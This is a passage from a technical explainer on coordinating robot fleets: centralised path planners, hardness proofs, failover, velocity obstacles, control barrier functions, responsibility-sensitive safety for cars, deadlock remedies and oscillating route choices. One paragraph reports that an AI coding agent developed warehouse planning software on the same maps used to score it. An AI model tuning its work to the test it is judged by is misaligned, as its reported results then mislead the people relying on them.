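| WPPL, which plans several steps ahead and then improves the plan | 42.79 | 1,809 ms | 19.86 | 1,187 ms |
| Choe's learned planner | 42.31 | 8.4 ms | 32.99 | 8.7 ms |

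In the warehouse, WPPL's extra computing more than doubled throughput. On the Berlin map it helped much less, and TrafficFlow outperformed WPPL in a fifth of the time. At each step, Choe's planner uses a neural network to score every cell once, and every robot's route calculation uses those scores. The network was trained on small maps with about a hundred robots each, none of them of Berlin. Choe, an independent researcher working alone, ran both the new planner and its rivals, so the comparison would benefit from replication. PIBT's speed is less in doubt. *Scalable Iterative Multi-Agent Path Finding under Turn Constraints* (2026) tested a version for robots that take time to turn. It needed 1.55 ms per step for 1,000 robots, and its computing time grew roughly in proportion to their number.

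Planning further ahead at this scale is harder. Sanjay and Li point out that standard tests let a robot leave its goal at once, whereas real robots stand still to load and unload, and queues form behind them. A planner that plans only one step ahead can't anticipate these queues. The usual alternative is to plan a fixed number of steps for the whole fleet, carry out the first few and then plan again, which is slow for large fleets. Sanjay and Li's planner, PUSH, staggers the work by replanning paths for only some of the robots at each step, while the rest keep their current paths. They report running it with 10,000 robots.

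The League of Robot Runners, a competition sponsored by Amazon Robotics, tests planners under a time limit. The 2024/5 season drew 1,513 submissions from 50 teams, according to Chen Zhe (2026), in *[2nd CFP] League of Robot Runners, 2026 Edition!*. Eder and colleagues used five of its 2024 problems, which have 100 to 800 robots and allow one second per step. The largest puts 800 robots on a map with 819 usable cells, leaving 19 empty. An AI coding agent spent two days rewriting and testing planning software for these problems. Early versions deadlocked after 54 tasks. The final version completed 4,253 on average, compared with 3,151 for the better of the two leading competition entries. The agent developed the software on the same maps used to test it, although the human entrants had also tuned theirs to particular maps.

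Amazon has said that DeepFleet, its set of AI models, will coordinate its warehouse robots and improve their travel time by 10%, but it did not explain in the announcement how it arrived at that figure. The research paper tests only how well the models predict robot movements. Four models forecast 60 seconds of traffic on seven warehouse floors that were not in the training data. The best overall uses data on the 30 robots nearest to the one it is predicting. Its predicted positions were off by 8.68 metres on average, after allowing for differences in timing, and its estimate of congestion delays was off by 3.4%. Another model treats the whole floor as an image and takes about 20 ms per step on a grid of 256 by 256 cells, however many robots are on it, but its errors of 25 metres and 187% are too large for its forecasts to be of much use.

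*DeepFleet* concludes that including the whole floor in the calculation for every robot uses a model's capacity inefficiently. The comparison is rough because the models differed in size and training data, but it suggests that a central planner may be able to plan mostly with local information.

### What the hardness proofs cover

Planning for 10,000 robots in milliseconds is consistent with well-known proofs that planning for many robots is intractable, because the proofs are about harder tasks.

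In *Structure and Intractability of Optimal Multi-Robot Path Planning on Graphs*, Yu and LaValle (2013) proved that planning paths for robots with given starts and goals on a graph is NP-hard when the plan must minimise the sum of arrival times, the latest arrival time or the total distance. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. The result concerns finding the best plan in the worst case, and finding any plan can be much easier. Kornhauser, Miller and Spirakis showed in 1984 that an efficient method exists for pebbles that move one at a time into empty places on a graph with two-way links.

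When robots are not confined to a graph, even deciding whether a plan exists can be intractable. In *On the Complexity of Motion Planning for Multiple Independent Objects*, Hopcroft, Schwartz and Sharir (1984) studied rectangles sliding inside a rectangular box. They proved that deciding whether the rectangles can get from one arrangement to another is PSPACE-hard, which means at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. The proof lets the number of rectangles grow, so it does not show that moving two or three is hard. The result is a reason to give warehouse robots marked lanes and plenty of empty floor.

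Finding the best set of plans is harder still when each robot follows its own plan and sees only part of the situation. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, 2002) proved this for a model in which actions have uncertain results, each robot receives its own incomplete observations, and all the robots share one score. The problem is to decide whether any set of separate policies can achieve a given expected score within a limited number of steps, no greater than the number of possible states. For two or more robots, this problem is complete for nondeterministic exponential time. No method can therefore solve every case in a time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. This conclusion does not depend on an unproved assumption, as the usual conclusion from NP-hardness does. If a single planner received all the observations,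 the problem could be solved with memory that grows only as a power of its size, and so would probably be easier.

Separate policies are harder to plan because each robot has incomplete information, so its policy must specify an action for every sequence of observations it might have received. Suppose a robot sees one of two things after each move, such as "clear" or "blocked", and must choose three actions in a row. Its policy must cover one situation at the first choice, two at the second and four at the third. With five possible actions in each situation, there are 5⁷ = 78,125 policies for one robot and about 6.1 billion pairs of policies for two. With ten actions in a row, a single robot has about 10⁷¹⁵ policies. The best policy for one robot also depends on the other's, so a designer can't simply optimise them one at a time.

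Planning separately takes little computation in practice because the robots don't look for the optimal plan. Each robot takes a reasonable route based on what it can see, and the fleet loses some time as a result. A central planner can also use a suboptimal plan, as PIBT does. Masoud's objection that a central controller's workload grows exponentially with the number of agents therefore applies to a planner that must find the best plan, but it is a weak argument against one that needs only a safe and reasonably good next step.

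### When robots run late

All these planners assume that robots move on schedule. In the four-cell corridor, B enters cell 2 just as A leaves it for the bay. If A's wheels slip and it leaves one step late, B collides with A.

One remedy is to send the robots the order in which they should use each cell, as well as a timetable. A robot enters a cell only when the one before it has reported leaving, so B would wait for A, however late A was. Delays can no longer cause a collision, but they spread, because every robot due to follow A also has to wait. If A breaks down completely, the planner has to make a new plan without it. The 2026 League of Robot Runners competition added random delays and had a separate track for software that only manages the execution of plans.

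Eder and colleagues built protection against delays into a planner for simulated warehouses of the automation company KNAPP, whose staff co-wrote the paper. The robots start and finish their moves at different times. The planner approves a move only if the space the robot will sweep through doesn't overlap with that of any move in progress or with any stationary robot, so approved moves can't collide, whatever their timing. It also checks that every robot could still return to a set of reserved positions after the move. If the oldest unfinished task takes too long, the planner pauses normal traffic, returns the robots to those positions and moves the robot doing that task to its goal by shifting the others around it.

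Under the paper's assumptions, this guarantees that every accepted task is eventually finished unless someone withdraws or replaces it. To keep this guarantee, the earliest version moved the robots almost one at a time and completed almost no orders. Later versions allowed more simultaneous moves as long as the way back remained open. In the largest warehouse, with 65 robots, the final version completed 775 orders an hour, compared with 488 for KNAPP's own tuned planner.

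### When the planner's information is old

A planner never knows exactly where a moving robot is now. If a robot travels at speed v, and a time τ passes between its observation and the arrival of the planner's instruction, it has moved

d = v × τ

A car at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) moves 3 metres during a 200-millisecond round trip, and the gap between it and a car approaching at the same speed shrinks by 6 metres. The car would move another 27 metres if planning took 1.8 seconds, as it did when WPPL planned for 10,000 robots. A warehouse robot at a tenth of the car's speed would move 2.7 metres in that time, which may be several cells.

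A central planner can compensate for delay by predicting where each robot will be when the instruction arrives and planning from there. This works well for robots on fixed lanes but badly for a car when the driver ahead has just braked. The planner can also leave a margin around each vehicle at least as large as the possible error in its position, but wider margins reduce the number of vehicles that fit on the road. The usual solution is to leave emergency braking to the vehicle, which decides whether the next few metres are clear. The planner still decides where vehicles should go and in what order, because those decisions can tolerate a delay of a second or so.

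### When the connection or the planner fails

A robot that loses its connection still has its last instructions, but these may become unsafe over time. Railways have long dealt with this problem by giving a train permission for one section of track at a time, and a fleet can do the same. Each robot receives a stretch of cells that no other robot may enter, and stops at the end unless it has received another. Sanjay and Li's planner similarly keeps a collision-free path for each robot, covering a fixed number of steps. At each step, the planner deletes the move just made and adds a wait at the end. If it finds no better path, the robot follows the old one and then stands still.

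Stopping is usually acceptable in a warehouse, where the planner can mark a stopped robot's cells as occupied and route the other robots around them. A multirotor drone uses its battery even while hovering, so its instructions need to include a landing place. A car can stop, but it may block a lane, as robotaxis did during an outage in Wuhan.

The planner is a single point of failure because every robot loses its instructions at once if it fails. The standard remedy is a second server that receives the same data and takes over when the first fails. Suppose each server is down 0.1% of the time, or almost nine hours a year. If they fail independently, both are down at the same time for only one millionth of the year, or about 32 seconds.

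The weakest part of that calculation is its assumption that the servers fail independently. Two servers with the same software can crash on the same input, and two in the same building share a power supply and a network connection. A faulty update may reach both within minutes. Operators can reduce these risks by keeping the servers in different places and updating one before the other.

The standby must also be sure that the main planner has stopped. If only the link between the two has broken, both may give orders, and each may send a robot into the same aisle. Designers can prevent this by making the right to give orders expire every few seconds unless a majority of a group of three or more machines renews it. The robots then get no new orders for a few seconds during a changeover and must rely on the instructions they already have.

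Another option is to divide the floor among several planners, as air traffic control divides the sky into sectors. If one planner fails, only its area stops, and each planner has fewer robots to plan for. But the planners must coordinate when a robot may cross a boundary, and a queue in one area can spread to the next before either planner accounts for it.

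## How do separate planners avoid collisions, and why do they get stuck?

A robot with its own planner can measure its neighbours' positions and speeds, but it has to make assumptions about what they will do next. The best-known collision-avoidance rules based on such assumptions are velocity obstacles, control barrier functions and, for cars, responsibility-sensitive safety. Each comes with an argument that robots following it will not collide under certain conditions, but these arguments do not show that the robots will reach their goals.

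### Velocity obstacles

A velocity obstacle is the set of velocities (speeds and directions) that would make robot A hit robot B if B kept its present velocity. Fiorini and Shiller named it in 1998. *Decentralised Multi-Robot Systems* (Claes, 2018) explains the idea and later work on it.

For two round robots, the set is a cone if we measure A's velocity relative to B's. The centre line of the cone points from A to B, and the angle θ between that line and either edge satisfies

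sin θ = R / d

where R is the sum of the robots' radii and d is the distance between their centres. A relative velocity inside the cone leads to a collision, and one outside it does not.

For example, suppose robots A and B, each with a radius of 0.5 m, are 10 m apart and driving straight at each other at 1 m/s each. Then sin θ = 0.1, so θ is about 5.7 degrees. A's velocity relative to B is 2 m/s along the centre line. The smallest change that takes it out of the cone is 2 × sin θ = 0.2 m/s, almost all of it sideways.

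In the original method, each robot assumes that the other will carry on as before, so each makes the whole change needed to avoid a collision. If that change is 0.2 m/s, A and B both swerve by 0.2 m/s, which is twice the total needed. When A recalculates a moment later, B's swerve alone is enough to prevent the collision, so A heads straight for its goal again. B does the same, which puts them back on a collision course, and the cycle repeats.

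Van den Berg and colleagues removed this oscillation in 2008 with the reciprocal velocity obstacle, in which each robot makes half the change needed to avoid the collision. In the example, each swerves by 0.1 m/s. If A then returned to its original course, B's swerve alone would not be enough to avoid the collision, so A stays on its new course, and B does the same.

Optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), which van den Berg and colleagues published in 2011, turns this into a rule that a robot can apply many times a second. Let v be A's present velocity, u the smallest change in relative velocity that leaves the cone, and n an arrow of length one in the direction of u. A may choose any new velocity v′ for which

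(v′ − v − u/2) · n ≥ 0

This requires A to change its velocity by at least half of u in the direction of n. B must change its velocity by at least half of u in the opposite direction. Their relative velocity therefore changes by at least the whole of u, whichever permitted velocities they choose. Melcer and colleagues' separate shields also ensure that every combination of permitted actions is safe. If A has several neighbours, it must satisfy one inequality for each, and it picks the permitted velocity closest to its preferred one.

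The rule depends on B making its half of the change. If B is a person or a robot with different software, it may not respond. A then makes half of the remaining change at each recalculation, so after five recalculations it has made about 97% of the full change. At ten recalculations a second, that takes half a second, which is harmless when the two are 10 metres apart but could be too long at one metre.

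The robots also have to pass on matching sides. In an exact head-on approach, both edges of the cone are equally close, so A has no geometric reason to prefer left or right. If both robots keep choosing the same side of a corridor, they are in a livelock. Claes describes a hybrid version from 2009 that enlarges the cone on one side so that a robot is less likely to choose the wrong side. Livelock is then rarer but still possible, because a third robot may block the preferred side.

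Crowds cause more trouble because every neighbour rules out some velocities. Near walls, the cones can cover all of them, since any movement would eventually hit something. The usual remedy is to count only collisions within the next few seconds, but a dense group may still leave a robot with no safe velocity. In one of Claes's examples, two robots meet in a corridor. The software represents each robot, together with the uncertainty about its position, as a circle. The circles are too wide to fit side by side, so neither robot can go forward. With a closer-fitting outline, they pass each other easily.

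The method also assumes that a robot can switch to any velocity at once. A robot with two driven wheels has to turn first, so it strays from the calculated path. Designers compensate by treating the robot as larger than it is, which makes crowding worse.

### Control barrier functions

For a robot that needs time to brake, the rule has to take account of speed as well as distance. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2017), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Collisions-Free Multirobot Systems*, give each pair of robots a margin

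h = √(2a(d − D)) − c

where d is the distance between the robots, D the smallest distance allowed, c the speed at which they are closing, and a the sum of their greatest possible decelerations. The square root is the highest closing speed from which the two could still brake in time. If each robot can brake at 1 m/s² and they are 4 metres further apart than D, that speed is √(2 × 2 × 4) = 4 m/s. If they are closing at 3 m/s, the margin is 1 m/s. They are safe as long as h is zero or more.

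A control barrier function is a margin like this, combined with a limit on how fast it may shrink:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive number that the designer chooses. The rule lets h fall quickly when it is large, but the permitted rate of fall approaches zero as h does. If the robots use up the margin as fast as the rule allows, h follows the curve h(0)e^(−αt), which never reaches zero. Wang and colleagues use h³ in place of h on the right-hand side, which has the same effect near zero. A larger α lets robots come closer before they have to slow down.

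The rate dh/dt depends on what both robots do, so a central computer could enforce the limit by choosing both accelerations together. Separate planners have to divide the limit between them. *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (Grover, Liu and Sycara, 2022) analyses a version in which each robot takes half. If each keeps to its half, together they meet the full limit. But a robot can't use any part of its neighbour's half, even when the neighbour is standing still and doesn't need it.

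Each robot then calculates the command it would give its motors if it were alone. If that command satisfies the constraints for every nearby robot, the robot uses it. Otherwise, it uses the closest command that does. Wang and colleagues tested this on wheeled robots by giving them orders that would have made them collide, such as swapping places in a confined area. With the help of a rule against deadlock, all the robots reached their goals without colliding.

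In a crowd, there may be no command that satisfies the constraints from every neighbour. *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2016) left for future work how to guarantee that a permitted command exists. Wang and colleagues solved this with emergency braking, which is always available because the margin already includes the braking distance.

### Responsibility-sensitive safety

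A self-driving car cannot rely on the vehicle in front to run the same software. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) therefore proposed rules based on the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua all worked at Mobileye, a developer of driver-assistance and self-driving systems. Their model, responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), expresses rules such as "do not hit someone from behind" as distances and accelerations.

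The following distance comes from a worst case. The car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it is assumed to be able to. The car behind takes a response time ρ to react, accelerates during that time, and then brakes only moderately. Let v₁ be the speed of the rear car, v₂ the speed of the front car, a the greatest acceleration during the response time, bₘᵢₙ the braking that the rear car will at least manage, and bₘₐₓ the hardest braking by the front car. The smallest safe gap is

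dₘᵢₙ = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / (2bₘᵢₙ) − v₂² / (2bₘₐₓ)

or zero if this is negative. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², bₘᵢₙ = 4 m/s² and bₘₐₓ = 8 m/s².

| Part of the calculation | Distance |
|---|---|
| Rear car before it brakes: 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² | 10.25 m |
| Rear car while braking from 21 m/s: 21² / 8 | 55.125 m |
| Front car while braking, subtracted: 20² / 16 | 25 m |
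| Smallest safe gap | 40.375 m |

If the gap becomes smaller than this, the rear car must make what RSS calls the proper response. It may accelerate at no more than a during the response time, and must then brake at bₘᵢₙ or harder until the gap is safe again. If it stops too close to the car in front, it must not start moving again.

The proof follows from how the safe distance is defined. A collision can happen only after the gap has become unsafe. When the gap first becomes unsafe, it is still just long enough for the rear car to stop in the worst case, and the rear car must now respond as the calculation assumed. It therefore stops in time or regains a safe gap. The same reasoning applies each time the gap becomes unsafe, so the proof is an induction over time, like the one for cars on a ring road.

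RSS also sets a similar minimum sideways distance. A situation is dangerous only when two cars are too close both lengthways and sideways, and whichever distance became unsafe last determines what they must do. If one car is following another, the rear car must brake. If two cars are side by side and one drifts towards the other, the drifting car must stop drifting.

A car in traffic has to satisfy the rules for all its neighbours at once. The rule for each neighbour sets an upper limit on the car's acceleration, so the car can obey the lowest limit. This works because RSS never requires a car to speed up when another comes up fast behind it. If it did, a car might have to accelerate for the car behind and brake for the one in front. Similar contradictions can arise at junctions between roads of different shapes, so RSS adds right-of-way rules.

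If every road user responded properly and stayed within the assumed limits, there would be no collisions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this "utopia". How useful this result is on a real road depends on those limits.

The rear car cannot know how hard the car in front can brake. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² rather than 8, the safe gap grows from 40.4 to 45.4 metres, and a car following at the shorter distance may hit it. Only an infinite bₘₐₓ, which assumes the car in front can stop instantly, covers every possibility, and it increases the gap to 65.4 metres. For cars 5 metres long, this reduces the capacity of a lane at 20 m/s from about 1,590 cars an hour to about 1,020. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off and want regulators to set the values. The rear car's own brakes matter even more. If rain reduces bₘᵢₙ from 4 to 3 m/s² while the car in front can still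 brake at 8, the safe gap grows to 58.8 metres.

The formula also depends on accurate measurements of speed and distance. If the rear car's sensors measure the front car's speed as 22 m/s when it is really 20 m/s, the calculated gap is 5.25 metres too short. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with sensing separately and propose at least two independent systems for detecting each object. As with a fleet's main and standby servers, the benefit depends on the two systems failing independently, and fog may affect both. The proof about driving decisions also assumes that the car's computers and software work as designed.

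The assumption about how other road users behave is the hardest to defend. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot avoid a collision if the cars around it all close in. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that the only way to avoid such situations is to stay in the car park. For one automated car among human drivers, they therefore promise only that it will not cause a collision. They also require it to swerve or brake to avoid other people's mistakes if it can do so without causing another accident.

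*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives formal proofs of the distance rules for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars travelling towards each other. It treats these as separate situations and assumes that a car must stop completely and change gear to switch between them. A car that rolls backwards down a hill would break that assumption.

When two cars approach each other in one lane, both must brake. At 20 m/s each, with the values used above, they need 130.75 metres between them. If both brake correctly and stop with their bumpers a metre apart, the rule then forbids either car to move forward. Either may reverse, but the distance rules don't require it.

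### Why safe robots can stop for good

Grover and colleagues prove that control barrier functions can lead to the same result. Two robots face each other, and each has its goal somewhere behind the other, on the line that joins them. Each robot's own controller drives it towards its goal at a speed proportional to the remaining distance. The robots can change velocity at once, so a simpler margin is enough, namely h = d² − D². When each robot takes half of the constraint, the speed at which it may approach the other is at most

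α(d² − D²) / (4d)

At first the robots are far apart and the limit is higher than their speeds, so it has no effect. As they get closer, the limit falls below one robot's speed and later the other's. From then on, both move at the limit. The table shows what happens if α is 1 per second, D is 1 metre and the robots are 5 metres apart when both reach the limit.

| Time | Distance apart | Speed of each robot |
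|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 5.00 m | 1.20 m/s |
| 1 s | 3.14 m | 0.70 m/s |
| 3 s | 1.48 m | 0.20 m/s |
| 6 s | 1.03 m | 0.01 m/s |

The distance between the robots approaches 1 metre and both speeds approach zero, so neither robot reaches its goal. Neither steers round the other because each controller chooses the permitted velocity closest to its preferred one, which points straight ahead. Moving sideways would bring the robot no closer to that velocity, so the controller's closest permitted choice is to stand still.

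Grover and colleagues show that the robots stop however strong their controllers are, because a stronger controller only makes a robot reach its limit sooner. They prove a similar result for three robots that start at the corners of a triangle and have to cross through the middle. When they tested this crossing with three small wheeled robots, the robots stopped and a person had to separate them.

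The robots get stuck because their controller treats avoiding collisions as a requirement and reaching the goal as only a preference. The controller also considers only the next moment, so it can't account for the later benefit of a short detour. Grover and colleagues cite simulations by Douthwaite and colleagues in which robots using velocity obstacles also became deadlocked in symmetrical situations.

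A deadlocked robot is like an object held still by balanced forces. Its goal pulls it forward, and the robots at distance D push it back. Robots can deadlock in many arrangements, and the number rises steeply with the size of the group, so it is difficult to write a separate escape routine for each.

### The freezing robot problem

A robot can also stop in a crowd even though everyone around it is moving. Trautman and Krause called this the freezing robot problem in 2010. It arises when a planner predicts each person's path separately, treats those paths as fixed, and looks for a route that avoids them all.

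Suppose a robot 0.6 metres wide has to pass through a stream of people with gaps of 1.2 metres between them. The planner allows for each person to drift up to 0.2 metres to either side for every second it looks ahead, so the gap it can count on after t seconds is 1.2 − 0.4t metres wide. The robot only just fits after 1.5 seconds, and the gap closes completely after 3. Every route that takes longer than 1.5 seconds to reach a gap looks unsafe, so the robot waits. Because people keep coming, the next calculation gives the same result.

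Better predictions would help here, but if the gaps between people were only half a metre wide, the robot would find no route even knowing exactly where everyone was going to walk. People get through crowds like this because others turn a shoulder or slow down for them. Trautman and Krause therefore proposed predicting the paths of the robot and the people together, so that the robot's plan can account for people making room.

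Similarly, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that a car changing lanes would block traffic in most countries if it had to find a gap so large that nobody else needed to adjust their speed. RSS therefore lets a car pull out of a side road if the driver with priority still has enough distance to stop. That driver may have to brake, but the required distance already accounts for how hard.

A planner that assumes others will give way can make progress in a crowd, but its safety partly depends on them. Somebody looking at a phone may not step aside, so the robot needs a second check, based on braking distance, that works even if nobody cooperates. Reciprocal avoidance carries less risk within a single fleet, where the operator knows that every robot uses the same rule.

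### Ways of breaking a deadlock

Two robots that reach a doorway at the same time need a way to decide which goes first. *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (Chandra, Singh and colleagues, 2025) attributes both deadlocks and oscillations to this kind of symmetry. Each remedy breaks the symmetry but depends on something the robots may not have.

| Remedy | What it needs | What it does not guarantee |
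|---|---|---|
| Priorities | An order that all the robots know | That a robot with low priority ever gets a turn |
| Keeping right | A shared convention and room to pass | Progress in a passage one robot wide |
| Random movement | No agreement at all | An end to the deadlock by any fixed time, or a short path |
| Detection and rotation | A reliable sign of deadlock and room to turn | Progress for four or more robots, on the existing proof |
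| Change of speed | A way to decide which robot is faster | Progress when two robots meet head-on in a narrow passage |

When robots are ranked by priority, the lower-ranked one has to find a way round the other. Yuan and Zhu (2022), in *Distributed Safe Learning and Planning for Multi-robot Systems*, note that ranking reduces the coordination the robots need. In an open hall, the lower-ranked robot can do all the swerving itself. In a corridor it has to back out, which the controller in the head-on example would never do, because reversing takes the robot away from its goal. Its planner must be able to set a temporary goal, such as a passing bay. Ranking the robots by how long they have waited gives each of them a turn eventually, provided they agree on the waiting times.

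If all robots keep to the right, they need no ranking. In Wang and colleagues' version of this idea, a robot that detects a deadlock adds a small sideways push to its intended movement. Every robot pushes to the same side relative to the direction it faces, so two robots facing each other move apart. *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2023) reports that rules of this type do better than random movement and that some come with proofs of optimality. But many of these rules don't work for more than three robots.

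Random movement needs no convention and works, though imperfectly, for groups of any size. Suppose two stuck robots in an open hall each choose left or right by tossing a coin. They have an even chance of moving to opposite sides of the hall and getting past each other. If they don't, they try again, and the chance that they are still stuck after five attempts is 1 in 32. They will almost certainly get free eventually, but there is no guaranteed time limit. Grover and colleagues also object that the controller that led the robots into the deadlock is still running afterwards, so it can lead them into another. The extra movements also make the robots' paths longer.

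A robot has to recognise a deadlock before it can deliberately resolve it. In *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution in Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)* (2019), each robot treats itself as deadlocked if its controller's command and its speed are both zero and it is not at its goal. The robots then circle each other at a safe distance until they have changed sides, and drive on. The paper proves that two or three robots reach their goals in this way and do not become deadlocked again. It leaves groups of four or more robots for later work because of the large number of possible arrangements.

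The test can also give false alarms, because a robot in a slow queue meets the same conditions. If it starts to circle, it gets in the way of robots that were about to move. *V-RVO* (2021) combines reciprocal velocity obstacles with a division of the floor into cells, one around each robot. It reduces false alarms by giving each robot one of three modes. A robot that detects a deadlock announces it by changing mode, and begins to change places only if a neighbour is also at a standstill. *Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement* (2025) uses a measure of risk to switch the resolution procedure on and off as the robots travel, so they leave their normal paths only when necessary.

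All these methods need some information about the group, even if it is only a convention that every robot knows. Grover and colleagues cite 2007 work by Duhaut and colleagues showing that robots cannot avoid deadlock if they share no information about the overall situation. Duhaut and colleagues proposed combining random moves with priorities.

### How far current methods have come

Chandra and colleagues survey methods for what they call social mini-games, which are encounters in places such as doorways, hallways and blind corners where robots will collide or get stuck unless at least one gives up its preferred path or timing. Formally, two robots are in a social mini-game if every pair of their preferred paths overlaps for longer than some minimum time, so there is no game if either robot has an equally good path that avoids the conflict. Most cases involve two to four robots, though a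 large building may contain many encounters at once.

The survey gives a simple way to recognise the difficult cases. A planner calculates the angle between the line joining two robots and their relative velocity, adjusted for the angle at which their paths meet. An angle near zero means that the robots are in an almost symmetrical situation and are competing for the same space. As the angle grows, a conflict becomes less likely.

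*LIVEPOINT* (2025) tries to prevent a deadlock before the robots stop. It checks whether two robots are heading for a deadlock and, if so, makes the smallest change in speed that will let one through the narrow place before the other arrives, without changing their paths. People often do this at doors, where one person slows down slightly so that neither has to stop.

For example, two robots approach a doorway from different directions. Each is 2 metres away and has to travel 3 metres to reach the doorway and clear it. The first moves at 1.0 m/s and the second at 0.9 m/s, so the second arrives after 2.2 seconds. To be clear by then, the first has to speed up to 1.35 m/s. Alternatively, the first can keep its speed and the second can slow down to 0.67 m/s. If the first robot can't go that fast, or the second would fall too far behind schedule, the first can speed up by less while the second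 slows down by less.

The theorem behind *LIVEPOINT* assumes that one robot is slightly faster than the other. Two real robots always differ in speed, but the difference may be smaller than their measurement error. Both might then classify themselves as the faster one and accelerate, or as the slower one and brake. To prevent this, they would need a serial number or some other tie-break. Changing speed also cannot get two robots past each other when they meet head-on in a corridor one robot wide.

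In some earlier methods, robots stay on fixed paths and resolve conflicts by speeding up or slowing down. According to *A Predictive Cooperative Collision Avoidance for Multi-Robot Systems Using Control Barrier Function* (2025), these methods have worked for small numbers of robots but cannot guarantee that every robot in a large system eventually arrives. Finding a general method that is both decentralised and provably optimal was an open problem in 2023, according to *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games*.

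Existing methods are hard to rank because their designers make different assumptions about whether the robots can communicate and whether safety or progress matters more. Chandra and colleagues propose common measures for comparing them. One is the flow rate, the number of robots that get through a gap divided by the width of the gap and the time they take. If four robots pass through a one-metre doorway in 8 seconds, the flow rate is 0.5 robots per metre per second. If they lose another 4 seconds circling one another, it falls to 0.33. Other measures cover the average delay compared with travelling alone, how fairly the robots share the burden of cooperating, and how much each robot disturbs the rest.

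Chandra and colleagues also suggest applying multi-agent path finding only to the robots involved in an encounter, while the rest of the fleet keeps using separate planners. Four robots at a doorway have only 5⁴ = 625 joint moves at each step, which one computer can search easily. The four robots must be able to communicate and must agree on who belongs to the group. If a fifth robot arrives while they are carrying out their plan, they have to treat it as a moving obstacle or plan again.

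## What happens when many robots change their plans at the same time?

A robot that changes its plan usually assumes that the others will keep to theirs. If they all change at once, their new plans may suit a situation that no longer exists.

Suppose 100 vehicles make repeated trips between a depot and a port, and each can take route A or route B. With n vehicles on a route, a trip along it takes

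T(n) = 10 + 0.1n minutes

At first, all 100 vehicles use route A, so a trip takes 20 minutes, while the empty route B would take 10. Every vehicle's planner receives these figures and picks B for the next trip. B then takes 20 minutes and A would take 10, so they all switch back. They can alternate indefinitely, taking 20 minutes per trip, although splitting evenly between the routes would take only 15. Each planner's choice of B would have been right if the other 99 vehicles had stayed on A, because a lone vehicle on B needs only 10.1 minutes.

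### Ways to stop the alternation

Each vehicle can toss a coin to decide whether to switch. Usually, between 40 and 60 of the 100 then switch, so trips on both routes take between 14 and 16 minutes.

A fair coin works here only because all the vehicles started on the same route. From a split of 60 to 40, it would move about 30 vehicles off the busier route and leave a split of 30 to 70, which is worse. If a vehicles are on the busier route and b on the other, (a − b)/2 of them need to move. Each vehicle on the busier route should therefore switch with probability

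p = (a − b) / (2a)

This gives one half for a split of 100 to 0 and one sixth for a split of 60 to 40. The vehicles don't have to negotiate, but they all need current counts and the same formula.

Vehicles can also wait for different lengths of time and check the figures again before switching. If 100 vehicles start on one of two routes and move one at a time, the first 50 switch, and the next finds both routes equally fast and stays. No vehicle can then save time by switching alone, though on other road networks a stable split can still be inefficient. This remedy also depends on fresh figures. If 20 vehicles switch between updates, the split goes from 100–0 to 80–20 to 60–40, then alternates between 40–60 and 60–40.

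A central planner can assign 50 vehicles to each route. But if its data are old, it can recreate the alternation between the routes. This can happen if it corrects any imbalance by moving half the difference from the fuller route to the other, using counts from the previous trip.

| Trip | Vehicles on A | Count the planner uses | Order for the next trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | Move 50 from A to B |
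| 2 | 50 | 100 | Move 50 from A to B |
| 3 | 0 | 50 | No change |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | Move 50 from B to A |
| 5 | 50 | 0 | Move 50 from B to A |
| 6 | 100 | 50 | No change |
| 7 | 100 | 100 | Move 50 from A to B |

Trip 7 repeats trip 1, so the cycle never ends, and the average trip takes 18.3 minutes. The planner can prevent this by allowing for its own recent orders. At trip 2, it would reduce the old count of 100 by the 50 vehicles it had just moved, and keep the even split. Separate planners can't make that correction unless they share their latest decisions with each other.

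### Adaptations that undo each other

Robots adapt more than just their routes, and one control loop may change something that another relies on. Weyns and colleagues mention a robot that adapts its navigation and battery use. Suppose its navigation loop speeds it up to make up for a delay, and its battery loop then slows it down to save charge. The robot falls further behind, so the navigation loop speeds it up again. Weyns and colleagues call the worst case "perpetual adaptation", in which conflicting local decisions keep a system changing, waste its resources and make it less stable.

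Conflicting adaptations can also settle into a bad combination without oscillating. *Towards the decentralized coordination of multiple self-adaptive systems* (Dragan, Metzger and Pohl, 2023) gives an example from cloud computing. A video service and an advertising service run on the same computers for one website, and both are meant to maximise its revenue. When demand rises, each can either lower the quality of what it shows or take more computing capacity. If the advertising service takes more capacity, the video service runs short and lowers its picture quality. Viewers then leave early and click on fewer advertisements, so the website loses revenue even though each service made a sensible choice from its own data.

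### Five ways to connect the loops

Weyns and colleagues describe five patterns for systems with several adaptation loops. The patterns differ in which of the four steps (monitoring, analysis, planning and execution) the loops coordinate and which a higher level performs. The table applies each pattern to the two routes.

| Pattern | Who carries out the steps | On the two routes | If one part fails |
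|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated control | Each vehicle has a full loop and coordinates every step with its peers | The vehicles agree which 50 will move | That vehicle stops adapting, and peers waiting for its agreement may be held up |
| Information sharing | Each vehicle has a full loop but shares only its monitoring | The vehicles exchange counts, then choose alone | That vehicle stops adapting, and the others lose its data |
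| Master/slave | Vehicles monitor and execute; one centre analyses and plans | The centre assigns 50 vehicles to each route | If the centre fails, no vehicle gets a new plan |
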